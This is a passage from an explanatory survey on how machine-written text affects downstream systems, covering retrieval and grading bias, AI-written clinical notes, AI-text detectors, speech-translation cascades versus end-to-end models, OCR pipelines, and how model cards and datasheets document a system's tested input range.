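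Researchers disagree about how much perplexity affects retrieval scores. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) used a two-stage regression to separate cause from correlation and concluded that low perplexity causes retrievers to overrate a document. In Huang and colleagues' data, however, the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. Such a weak effect could still determine which of two equally relevant versions of a passage ranks higher.

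Xion and Nejdl tested such pairs, measuring perplexity with the retriever's own encoder. If low perplexity caused the preference, the more predictable version should usually have received the higher score. For Contriever on the science abstracts, it did in only 42 per cent of pairs before training on MS MARCO and 46 per cent afterwards. Low perplexity is therefore more likely a sign of machine text than the property retrievers respond to, and nobody has yet identified that property. Xion and Nejdl also cite studies in which retrieval models favoured AI-generated images and videos.

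### Models that choose or grade texts

Language models now select and grade texts. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues adapted a method from research on hiring discrimination. They asked models to choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. According to the news site ITC.ua, the models consistently favoured the machine-written descriptions, and GPT-4 had a stronger preference than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1.

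These models are now old. Their preference for machine-written descriptions is not necessarily an error, because those descriptions may be clearer. Human judges would have to compare the same pairs to settle this. One of the researchers expects a similar effect for job applications, school assignments and grants, but this extrapolates from choices between products, papers and films.

Graders can also react to an author's name. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that AI judges' scores changed with the author label attached to a text, in a similar pattern for human-written and machine-written texts. The same researcher's earlier study of human writing found that labels could raise or lower scores. Claude rated one text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini rated another 0.28 lower. Because this effect comes from the label rather than the text's style or content,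 an integrator can avoid it by removing the label before grading.

### AI summaries in medical records

Hospitals use language models both to write notes and to read them. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how AI-written notes affect a model that later reads the record. Seven models read the notes from 300 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and wrote the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers compared the results with the clinician's version.

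The researchers inserted AI summaries of earlier notes until these made up 5 to 50 per cent of the record. In other versions, they inserted the same amount of text in the same places, but copied it from earlier human notes or took it from standard templates.

When AI summaries filled half the record, an AI judge rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale than with copied snippets of human text, and 0.43 points lower than with template text. When they filled a quarter, all seven readers' output was less similar to the clinician's text than with copied notes, by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points on a measure of shared word sequences. The researchers call the effect modest, about half as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

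To separate the effects of wording and content, Liu and colleagues had the AI writer rephrase the copied human notes without changing the facts. Rephrasing changed the main reader's similarity score by at most 0.07 points. When AI summaries made up half the record, the score was 0.92 points lower than with the rephrased notes, so the harm came from the summaries' content. One of the seven readers had written the inserted notes itself, and it was affected about as much as the main reader.

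The main reader wrote longer summaries when half the record was AI-written, with about five more claims in each. The share of claims that the clinician's version supported fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the share it contradicted rose by only 0.6. Many of the extra claims may therefore be true details that the clinician left out, in which case the main problem is that the reader chose less well what to include. When AI summaries made up only a tenth of the record, the main reader made about two more claims and the supported share was 1.2 points lower, but rated accuracy was 0.13 points higher than with rephrased human notes. A gain this small among so many comparisons could be chance.

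A second experiment examined unsupported diagnoses. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who mentions that a cancer is unlikely to have returned because the patient keeps asking about it, not because the doctor suspects it. An AI writer may then record a recurrence as a possibility that doctors are considering. To imitate such errors, the researchers had the AI writer add a disease absent from the record and describe it as possible. The comparison record contained the same rephrased passage without the disease.

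The main reader repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6 per cent of cases when the disease often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 per cent when it rarely does. Rates for five other readers ranged from 2.5 to 31.2 per cent. The readers still almost always described the disease as possible. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed, so a hospital that relied on them would not notice the error.

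The two readers rated most accurate repeated the added diagnoses most often, perhaps because they left out less of the record. All the readers were told to repeat uncertain findings with the same degree of uncertainty, so they were following instructions when they passed on the diagnoses. Speech enhancers that generate plausible but wrong sounds create the same problem for a recogniser.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses and considered only 14 unsupported. The main reader had repeated 7 of those 14, and the clinician thought 5 of the 7 would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

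The experiment shows that such errors can spread, but not how often they occur in hospitals. The records are older than AI documentation tools, and the researchers created all the AI text themselves. About 95 per cent of the added diagnoses used the exact title from a disease classification, which is not how clinicians usually write. The study did not test whether an unsupported diagnosis written by a person would spread just as easily. The effect differs from model collapse, in which training on generated data makes models deteriorate, because the readers here received no new training.

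### Higher scores for the wrong reason

Machine text can also make a component look better than it is. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They trained a classifier on human-written hypotheses and withheld the premises. With three possible answers, it should have been right about a third of the time. It was right for 72 per cent of new human-written hypotheses and 88 per cent of those GPT-4 wrote from the same instructions.

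The classifier had learned which words give away the label. When asked for a sentence that contradicts a picture caption, both people and GPT-4 often write that somebody is sleeping. GPT-4's sentences are also more repetitive. The word "swimming" occurs more than 16,000 times in its roughly 134,000 training pairs, and 92 per cent of those occurrences are in contradictions. Label quality does not explain the higher score, since the researchers agreed with 94 per cent of GPT-4's labels and 93 per cent of the human ones.

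A developer who tests a component on machine-written examples, perhaps because they are cheaper, could therefore measure a gain that disappears with human users. Part of this gain comes from what GPT-4 writes about, so rephrasing the sentences might not remove it.

### Detectors and the ageing of human writing

Developers of AI-text detectors need reliable examples of both human and machine writing. They usually collect human texts from before 2022, when few people used language models, and have models rewrite them for the machine examples. Detectors trained this way can be almost perfect on texts like those in their training data, but they can mislabel other human writing as machine-generated.

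Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector on nine kinds of text, such as news summaries, reviews and stories, and tested it on a tenth. They did this ten times, leaving out a different kind each time. The detector gave 60.4 per cent of 5,000 human texts from the omitted kinds a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Over 99 per cent of its probabilities for human and machine texts were either below 0.05 or above 0.95, and about three in ten of these confident classifications were wrong.

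The average AUC was still 0.934, because AUC counts a human text scored at 0.96 and a machine text scored at 0.99 as correctly ranked, even though a user would see both flagged as machine-generated. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts, the detector found 59 per cent of machine texts on average, compared with 80 per cent on familiar kinds of text.

Combining the original detector's outputs with ten labelled examples of each class from the new kind of text raised this to 69 per cent. The change of source did less harm on a separate collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, where a detector trained on all ten kinds of text found 90 per cent of the machine answers at the same false-alarm rate, without adaptation.

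Human writing also changes over time. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) measured the effect of this change on detectors by pretending that language models had become common after 2010. They trained detectors on abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 and tested them on later abstracts, up to 2020, which people had almost certainly written. The share of human sentences that one detector correctly classified fell from 85.9 per cent in 2010 to 73.4 per cent in 2020. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written gave 2.3 per cent for 2010 and 15.1 per cent for 2020, although the true figure was close to zero.

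Studies that use such methods to track the spread of AI writing may therefore overestimate it. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to later ones. The estimated increase in AI use was more than three times the estimate from a method that adapts to current texts. The true figure is unknown, but the commercial detector Pangram gave an estimate close to that of the adaptive method, which suggests that a large and varied training set can offset the ageing of a detector, at least so far.

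The adaptive method learns from known machine texts and a batch of unlabelled current texts. In the 2010 simulation, it still recognised 89.8 per cent of human sentences from 2020, but it was worse at detecting machine text. The results come from scientific abstracts, mostly judged one sentence at a time, so the rate of ageing may differ for other writing.

New language models cause a similar problem with machine-written text, but developers can solve it more easily. After the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34 per cent of the abstracts GPT-5.4 wrote, although the company reported a detection rate of 99.5 per cent. A new version of the detector in May did much better in their test. Developers can generate as many examples from a new model as they need. Recent human writing is harder to obtain, because any text on the internet may now be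 machine-written, and people who are paid to write without AI may not write as others do.

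## Error propagation in speech and language cascades compared with end-to-end models

Speech translation software turns speech in one language into text in another. In a cascade, a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a separately built model translates it. An end-to-end model maps the recording to the translation with no fixed transcript in between. The transcript in a cascade is another case of machine-generated text reaching a component trained on human writing. Because both designs do the same task, researchers can compare them to estimate how much the interface between recogniser and translator degrades the translation.

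### What a cascade leaves out

Let x be the recorded speech, t a possible transcript and y a possible translation. The probability of a translation is a sum over all possible transcripts:

p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) p(y | t, x)

Hermann Ney set out this kind of decomposition for speech translation in 1999. It is exact because it follows from the rules of probability alone. A simple cascade approximates it by dropping x from the last factor, so that the translator uses only the transcript, and by replacing the sum with the single term for the most probable transcript.

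In an invented example, a recogniser considers three transcripts of an English sentence, and each has one certain translation into German.

| Transcript | Probability | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| It weighs fifteen pounds | 0.40 | A: Es wiegt fünfzehn Pfund |
| It weighs fifty pounds | 0.35 | B: Es wiegt fünfzig Pfund |
| It weighs fifty pound | 0.25 | B: Es wiegt fünfzig Pfund |

The cascade passes on the first transcript and outputs A. But B has a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so A is more likely wrong than right. Neither component made a mistake by its own standard, since the recogniser returned the most probable transcript and the translator translated it correctly. The problem comes from the interface, which can carry only one transcript and no probabilities.

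The first loss comes from this early commitment, and the second is the loss of information that the transcript cannot hold. In English, "French teacher" with the stress on "French" means someone who teaches French (in German, "Französischlehrer"), and with the stress on "teacher" it means a teacher from France ("französischer Lehrer"). The words are the same, so even a perfect translator working from a perfect transcript would have to guess. *Is 42 the Answer to Everything in Subtitling-oriented Speech Translation?* (2020) argues more generally that any transcript, however accurate, holds less information than the audio.

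The third loss is in the translator's estimate of p(y | t). Most translators are trained on edited writing, whereas transcripts contain hesitations, broken-off sentences and misrecognised words. Many cascades therefore include a step that restores punctuation and capital letters, as *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) describes. This makes the transcript more like the translator's training text but does not mark the misrecognised words. Sperber and Paulik name all three losses in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (2020). They criticise work on end-to-end models for often citing only early commitment as its motive and seldom analysing the other two losses.

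### Why component accuracies do not multiply

If a recogniser gets 90 per cent of sentences right and a translator gets 90 per cent right, it is tempting to expect 81 per cent from the cascade. The actual figure follows from the earlier formula for repaired upstream errors, a + (1 − a) r, once the translator's own mistakes are included:

a b + (1 − a) r

Here a is the share of correct transcripts, b is the translator's accuracy on them, and r is its accuracy on the faulty ones. Multiplying a by b assumes that r is zero, although many recognition errors are harmless ("fifty pound" for "fifty pounds"). If the translator is right for half of the faulty transcripts, the cascade's accuracy is 86 per cent. The value of b may also be wrong, because the translator's supplier probably measured it on written text. If b is 80 per cent for spoken sentences, the cascade's accuracy falls to 77 per cent.

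Iranzo-Sánchez, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task*, describe a cascade that translates English conference talks into German while the speaker is still talking. Given correct transcripts of complete talks, their translator scored 41.5 on BLEU, a measure of the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Their recogniser got about 8.5 per cent of words wrong. The live system scored 32, whereas a drop in proportion to the recogniser's errors would have given about 38. Recognition errors explain only part of the drop from 41.5, since the live translator also worked with unfinished sentences, and the reference translations resembled those of systems that wait for the speaker to finish.

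The estimate can also be too pessimistic. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (Luu and Bojar, 2025) compares a cascade of the recogniser Whisper and the translator NLLB with a joint model trained to write an English transcript and a German translation together. On one test set, the joint model's transcripts had a word error rate of 22.6 per cent, almost twice Whisper's 11.8. Its translations scored higher on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality (70.3 against 65.3), but slightly lower on BLEU (39.6 against 41.9). On talks from the collection it was trained on, its transcripts were again worse, but its translations were better on both measures. Choosing between the systems by their transcripts would therefore have favoured the cascade in both tests. The joint model used a larger and newer language model than the cascade did, which may account for much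 of its advantage in translation.

### Remedies and the losses they address

Passing several transcripts to the translator, with their probabilities, reduces early commitment but does not restore the stress on "French". The number of transcripts also matters. In the example above, a translator that received only the first two would still choose A, by 0.40 to 0.35. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) reports that the best recognition result may not lead to the best translation, and that combining several candidates can improve translation significantly.

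Training the translator on faulty transcripts addresses their mismatch with clean text, since the translator can learn to ignore a repeated word or repair a garbled phrase. But it can't learn to turn "fifteen" back into "fifty" in "It weighs fifteen pounds", because nothing in the sentence indicates an error.

An end-to-end model can in principle avoid all three losses, but it needs recordings paired with translations, which are much scarcer than transcribed speech or translated text. Speech language models are a more recent response to this scarcity. They are built by training a language model that has already learned many languages from text to accept sound as well. Some of these models first write a transcript and then translate using both the recording and the transcript. Such a model can use p(y | t, x) instead of the cascade's p(y | t), so it could in theory recover emphasis and correct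 its own transcript.

Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, tested whether a model of this kind uses the recording. They trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model to accept English speech and translate it into six European languages. They then ran it with both the recording and the transcript, and again with the transcript alone.

In the first test, they estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the translation, and the recording's share was 2.3 per cent. In the second, they replaced part of a correct transcript with fluent but unrelated words, so that "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick". The recording contradicted the altered text, yet translation quality fell almost as fast as it did when the model had no recording. The third test used pairs of recordings with the same words but different emphasis,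 which require different translations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 16.6 with the recording and 15.3 without it.

The researchers then trained another version after corrupting a quarter of the transcripts in its translation examples in the same way. Its use of the recording rose to 5.1 per cent, and its translations hardly deteriorated even when 30 per cent of the words in a transcript were wrong. Unlike a text-only translator, it could check the transcript against the recording. The gain on emphasis was small, from 16.6 to 17.7, possibly because the system first reduces speech to a sequence of 500 types of sound unit, which may remove much of the emphasis before the language model receives it.

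A third version was trained mostly on examples without any transcript. It scored highest for quality on ordinary test sentences (89.0, compared with 87.8 for the version trained on corrupted transcripts and 86.7 for the original), but it was only slightly more resistant to transcription errors than the original. A developer who looked only at the ordinary score would have chosen this version over the one most resistant to recognition errors. The experiments used only one base model, so other speech language models may use the recording more.

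### Comparisons in widely spoken languages

Cascades have done well in the yearly competitions of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). Luu and Bojar note that every system in the 2024 offline track, where software may process the whole recording before translating, was a cascade. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that cascades beat direct models again in the 2025 round. The organisers have made the task harder over the years by adding new languages, domains and speaking styles (*Offline ST track*, 2026), so a ranking from one round may not hold in the next.

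Hearing to Translate, a broader comparison by Papi and colleagues, covers 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs, all with English on one side, and includes only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Four speech models (Whisper, Seamless, Canary and OWSM) translated directly where they could. Paired with each of three language models (Aya, Gemma 3 and Tower+), they also served as recognisers in twelve cascades. The other six systems were speech language models. A scoring model estimated the quality of each translation from 0 to 100 without a reference translation and gave text in the wrong language the worst possible score. According to earlier research, when two systems' scores differ by 2 points, human judges agree with the ranking about 90 per cent of the time.

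| Condition | Strongest systems | Notable weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | Best cascades, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni | Most other speech language models fell behind Whisper and Seamless |
| Background noise | Speech language models, except Spire | Every system lost at least 38% in a babble of voices |
| Two languages in one sentence | Voxtral, Whisper cascades | Whisper alone was well behind both |
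| Stuttering and repetitions | Voxtral, DeSTA2, Whisper cascades | Seamless, OWSM and Phi-4-Multimodal lost 43–75% |
| Accents | Seamless, alone or in a cascade | Cascades lost 32–49% on Mandarin dialects |
| Emotional speech | Cascades, Qwen3-Omni | Most other speech language models were less stable |
| Whole talks | Cascades with Canary or OWSM, Voxtral | DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio lost over 90% |
| Names and technical terms | Cascades with Tower+ | Overall quality only partly predicted accuracy |
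| Gender | Cascades with Tower+ | Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio handled men's roles much better than women's |

The result for noise shows early commitment at work. Papi and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the recognisers often wrote words nobody had spoken. The language model had no access to the recording, so it passed these inventions on or made them worse. (A denoiser in front of the recogniser would not be a safe remedy, given the harm that speech enhancement did to recognition in other tests.)

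The result for emotional speech is more surprising, because a transcript leaves out emotion. It fits Romero-Díaz and colleagues' finding that a model with access to a recording does not necessarily use it. The scoring method may also have helped the cascades, because a scoring model that reads only text can miss meaning conveyed only by the voice, and so would not penalise a system for losing it. Human judges still notice such losses. In *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) report that the best system was 1.2 points below human performance on a 5-point scale.

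Results on clean speech were also a poor guide to results on other recordings. With Aya as the translator, cascades using Whisper and Seamless both scored 93.2 on clean sentences translated from English. On clips from YouTube videos, which are longer and have background noise, the Whisper cascade scored 66.2 and the Seamless cascade 36.6. An integrator who tested only on the clean sentences would have had no reason to prefer either recogniser.

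Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades are the most reliable design overall. This fairly describes the average system, but the best systems of each kind differ little. When a small group of native speakers rated one leading system of each kind out of 100, the cascade averaged 81.7, the speech language model 80.4 and the direct model 78.3. The direct model was clearly best from English into Spanish and clearly worst into Chinese.

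The comparison also mixes the effect of the design with that of the language model. To separate them, the researchers built cascades around Qwen3, which is from the same family as the language model in Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni beat the best of these cascades on five of seven tests of clean or general speech and lost on two. No difference exceeded 1.4 points. With similar language models, then, the interface inside the cascade lowers scores only slightly on ordinary speech, but more in noise. Qwen3-Omni's advantage required extra training to connect sound to the language model, while the cascades used existing parts.

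### Nigerian languages and spoken output

End-to-end models do better in *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which compares them with cascades on Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin. The speech came from 284 people reading sentences from news texts and other collections. For written translations in both directions, a fine-tuned version of the end-to-end model SeamlessM4T beat the cascades overall, and Google's Gemini 3.1, a speech language model, beat both.

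For Yorùbá-to-English translation, a cascade using the translator NLLB scored 50.6 on a version of COMET for African languages. The fine-tuned SeamlessM4T scored 60.3, and Gemini, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 65.9. The cascade's score depended heavily on the translator, falling to 35.5 when the researchers kept the recogniser but replaced NLLB with Tiny Aya.

Some of SeamlessM4T's advantage came from fine-tuning on local data, which raised its scores for translation into English from 14.6 to 54.9 for Hausa and from 20.6 to 52.4 for Igbo. The researchers apparently used the recogniser and translators in the cascades as supplied, so the comparison does not show how a cascade tuned on the same recordings would perform. They did not fine-tune Gemini either, so this objection does not apply to it, but Gemini is proprietary, and its size and training data may matter more than its design.

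The ranking changed when the systems produced spoken translations. Bilingual judges rated translations of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá into spoken English from 0 to 100. Gemini averaged 88.4, the cascade 65.7 and SeamlessM4T 30.8. Gemini's system was partly a cascade, because it produced the translation as text and a separate model converted the text to speech. SeamlessM4T scored lowest on Hausa, at 4.1. It does not support Hausa, so the researchers had labelled the language as Arabic, which belongs to the same family. On Yorùbá, SeamlessM4T scored 59.3, much closer to the cascade's 74.7.

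The choice of measure also matters more when the output is speech. Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, compared cascades and end-to-end models in 1,248 combinations of system and language and found that no design was best on every measure. The best and worst systems differed by over 30 per cent in how natural they sounded and how well they preserved the speaker's voice, but by only a few points in translation quality.

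The two kinds of system also make different errors. Maltais and colleagues sorted the errors in translations from English by word type. The cascade's errors were concentrated on symbols, numbers and punctuation, which a recogniser can easily write in the wrong form. Gemini made few errors on numbers and more on verbs and adverbs. An integrator who translates prices or doses may therefore need a different system from one who translates speeches, even if the systems' average scores are equal.

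### Recognition errors in scanned documents

Software that answers questions about scanned documents is often a cascade too. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of a page into text, a retriever finds the passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes the answer.

Suppose that OCR software reads each character correctly 99 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent. It will then read a ten-letter company name correctly about 90 per cent of the time. If the name occurs three times on the relevant page, a keyword search will miss that page less than once in a thousand searches, so a developer who tested only the retriever would find almost no effect from OCR errors. But the amount the company owes may appear on the page only once. If it has five digits, the software will misread it about 5 per cent of the time, and the language model will put the wrong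 amount into a fluent answer.

OCR errors are often not independent. A worn typeface that makes one "m" look like "rn" does so throughout the page, so all three copies of the name can be wrong together. In the worst case, the search would miss the page almost 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent.

The three losses from speech translation also occur here. The OCR software outputs only one reading of each smudged digit. Plain text omits the line through a deleted clause. It also loses the position of a figure in a table, so last year's revenue can end up next to this year's date. A retriever trained on clean text may represent a misspelled name poorly. A model that reads the page image directly can avoid the intermediate text, but it may misread the same smudged digit. With either design, linking an answer to its place on the page lets a person compare it with the original.

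### Inspection and the limits of end-to-end models

A transcript shows where an error began. If the speaker said "fifty" and the German translation has "fünfzehn" (fifteen), an engineer can check the transcript to see which component to correct. A person can also correct the transcript before it goes to the translation component.

Researchers can also swap the components of a cascade to find the source of an error. Papi and colleagues compared how well each system translated sentences about men and women in various occupations. Across all four recognisers, the gap was 25 to 27 per cent in favour of men in cascades with Gemma 3, and 3 to 4 per cent in favour of women in cascades with Tower+. The bias therefore came from the language model, and an integrator could reduce it by replacing that one part, which isn't possible in an end-to-end model.

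Some end-to-end models also output a transcript, which *Listen, Understand and Translate* (2020) recommends using to check whether a wrong translation began with a recognition error. This transcript is weaker evidence than a cascade's, because the translation need not depend on it. Luu and Bojar's model produced much worse transcripts than Whisper but still produced competitive translations, so some of its transcription errors probably did not carry over into the translation. In Romero-Díaz and colleagues' original model, the transcript was a good guide to the translation, but only because the model relied so little on the recording. A model that relies more on the recording will be harder to check by its transcript.

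An end-to-end model removes the inner interface but keeps the outer one. It still has an operating envelope, which depends on the languages, accents, noise and recording lengths in its tests. DeSTA2 worked on single sentences but failed on whole talks, although both are valid audio. The envelope may be narrower than a cascade's because less data is suitable for it. Romero-Díaz and colleagues had more than 10,000 hours of transcribed English speech, but only about 500 hours with translations.

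An end-to-end model's range of supported inputs is also harder to extend. In a cascade, an integrator who needs Hausa can put a Hausa recogniser in front of an existing translator, but must then test the two together. To add Hausa to an end-to-end model, they need Hausa recordings with translations and a supplier that permits retraining.

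## Model cards, datasheets and data statements as records of the validated domain

An integrator needs to know which inputs a supplier tested a system on, whether the system is a cascade or an end-to-end model. In 2018, researchers proposed three kinds of document that could record this: model cards for trained models, datasheets for datasets, and data statements for language datasets. Together they can describe most of an operating envelope, but developers seldom fill in the relevant parts.

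### What the founding papers ask for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Five of its sections bear on the operating envelope:

- Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope. One example in the paper is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), which amounts to an input range in plain language.
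- Factors: groups of people, instruments (such as a type of camera) and environments (such as poor light) that could affect performance. Developers list the factors they consider relevant and the factors they tested, and explain any difference.
- Evaluation data: which test sets the developers used, why they chose them and how they preprocessed them. The tests should include difficult cases as well as typical ones.
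- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.
- Caveats: further concerns, such as groups missing from the test data.

A model card's factors section can reveal untested conditions. The example card for a smile detector in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists camera type, lens, lighting and humidity among the relevant factors, but age and gender are the only factors tested. An integrator who wanted to use the detector in dim light would know to test it there first.

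*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. It asks whether a dataset is a sample of something larger, how its creators chose the sample and whether they checked that it was representative. It also asks about the proportions of subpopulations, when the data was collected, which examples were removed and how missing values were handled. The answers would cover many of the hidden choices that make up a model's implicit input specification.

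The comparison with electronics is imperfect because a dataset's datasheet describes data that someone may later use to build or test a component, not the component itself. An integrator also needs to know which dataset the developers used for testing and how well the model performed on it. That information belongs in the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest publishing alongside the datasheet.

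Bender and Friedman (2018) introduced data statements in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. Developers give the language variety both as a standard code and in words, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, California. They list the age, gender, native language and other characteristics of the speakers (a term that includes writers) and of the annotators who labelled the data. They also record the speech situation, including the time and place, the intended audience, and whether people spoke or wrote spontaneously.

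Bender and Friedman want developers to state explicitly when such information is unavailable. An integrator then knows what to test. Even basic facts were often missing at the time. The paper cites surveys of two conferences in which 33 to 81 per cent of papers did not name the language studied, which always appeared to be English.

### One envelope, written twice

Suppose that a supplier sells a triage classifier that reads the messages patients send to their clinic and marks each one urgent or routine. A typical entry in its model card might read:

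> Intended use: sorts patient messages to support clinical staff. Evaluation: 96 per cent accuracy on a large and diverse set of real messages. Limitations: the model can make mistakes and should not replace clinical judgement.

All of this could be true and still be of little use. For example, if 5 per cent of the test messages were urgent, a program that marked every message routine would be right 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the entry an integrator needs, with invented figures, and where each item belongs in the three documents.

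| Item | Entry | Closest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 12,000 messages from adults at 14 clinics in one region, 600 of them urgent | Datasheet: composition. Data statement: speakers |
| Meaning of "urgent" | Needs a reply the same day, in the judgement of two nurses | Datasheet: labelling. Data statement: annotators |
| Period | January to December 2023 | Datasheet: collection. Data statement: situation |
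| Preprocessing | Earlier messages quoted in replies removed | Datasheet: preprocessing. Model card: evaluation data |
| Length | 20 to 300 words; all others excluded | Model card: out-of-scope uses |
| Language | English 96%, Spanish 4% | Data statement: language variety |
| Machine-written messages | Share unknown. In a separate test on 200 urgent messages, the classifier found 180 as written and 168 after a language model had rephrased them | None |
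| Overall results | Found 540 of 600 urgent messages; wrongly flagged 456 of 11,400 routine ones | Model card: quantitative analyses |
| Results at the edges | Found 15 of 24 urgent messages in Spanish, and 30 of 40 with 20 to 29 words | Model card: quantitative analyses |
| Untested | Messages about children, dictated or machine-translated messages, other languages | Model card: factors, caveats |

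Suppose a clinic receives 40 per cent of its messages in Spanish and urgent messages are equally common in both languages. The classifier found 91 per cent of urgent messages in English (525 of 576) and 62.5 per cent in Spanish, so this clinic can expect it to find about 80 per cent of its urgent messages (0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.625). The Spanish figure is based on only 24 urgent messages and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 43 to 79 per cent, so the clinic's overall figure could be from about 72 to 86 per cent. A children's clinic would learn that none of the figures apply to it. From the first entry, both clinics might have expected 96 per cent.

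None of the three papers includes a prompt about machine-written messages, because all three predate the widespread use of language models for writing. The longer entry also requires work beyond writing it. A program can count words and identify languages, but nurses would have to label several hundred more urgent Spanish messages to narrow the interval to a few percentage points.

### How developers fill in the documents

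Most studies of completed documents use Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories as they stood in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card. Of these cards, 74.3 per cent had a section on training, but only 17.4 per cent had one on limitations and 15.4 per cent had one on evaluation. Among the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models, 39 per cent had a section on limitations and 47 per cent had one on evaluation.

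Even the completed sections often lacked what an integrator needs. Only 30 per cent of the limitations sections, or about 5 per cent of all cards, discussed limitations of the data, such as gaps in coverage. For the most popular models, 89 per cent of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production. The evaluation sections tended to give averages over whole test sets, which can hide a weakness like the one in Spanish.

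Model cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them for 67 per cent of models, with a median length of about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, by January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) had one. Three-quarters of the 500 had safety-specific fields, but these often contained general warnings that the model may generate harmful content, with no description of how the model was tested or when it fails.

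*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports higher completion rates from a sample of 100 cards. More than 90 per cent included evaluation metrics and about 60 per cent mentioned out-of-scope uses. Limitations were often mentioned but seldom described in depth. The sample is small, and the researchers counted differently from Liang and colleagues, so the difference does not measure progress since 2022.

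*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), a much larger study, suggests little progress in documenting limitations. It used a tool to convert the documentation of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into structured records. Technical limitations appeared in 16.7 per cent of the records, close to the 2022 figure of 17.4 per cent, although the samples and methods differ. The share was 49 per cent for models whose documentation linked to a paper and named a dataset, and 7 per cent for models whose documentation did neither.

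The same study found no records with an intended use or an evaluation metric. The tool probably failed to extract this information, since other researchers have found both kinds in many cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

Dataset documentation is weakest on where the data came from. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.5 per cent described the source data and 6.8 per cent had a section on bias and limitations. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators most often completed the section on uses and least often those on collection and processing. The study of mismatches between development teams found the same gap. Many integrators cannot look up a datasheet because they do not know which dataset was used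 to train the model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models, of which only 14 per cent disclosed their training datasets.

The most-downloaded models have fuller cards than the average model, but among the top 500, Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related terms in its card. That number depended more on who developed the model.

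### Machine-readable successors

Newer formats store documentation in fields that software can read. A program can check a clinic's messages against a limit such as "20 to 300 words" only if the format has such a field for that limit.

*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a format that describes a dataset's attributes, files, structure and meaning, so that machine-learning software can load the data directly (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024). If the supplier published the test messages with a Croissant description, an integrator's program could load them and find the shortest and longest. But patient messages are confidential, so the supplier would have to calculate the range of lengths and declare it. The supplier would also have to link the declaration to the classifier, because Croissant describes datasets,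 not the models tested on them.

SPDX is a standard for software bills of materials, which list a piece of software's parts, licences and dependencies. Its AI profile extends these lists to models. According to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, the profile has optional free-text fields for limitations, training and data preprocessing. The supplier can write "20 to 300 words" under limitations, but a program cannot reliably tell that this is a length range measured in words. The examples for the training field in SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* include data sources, algorithms and accuracy figures in a single string.

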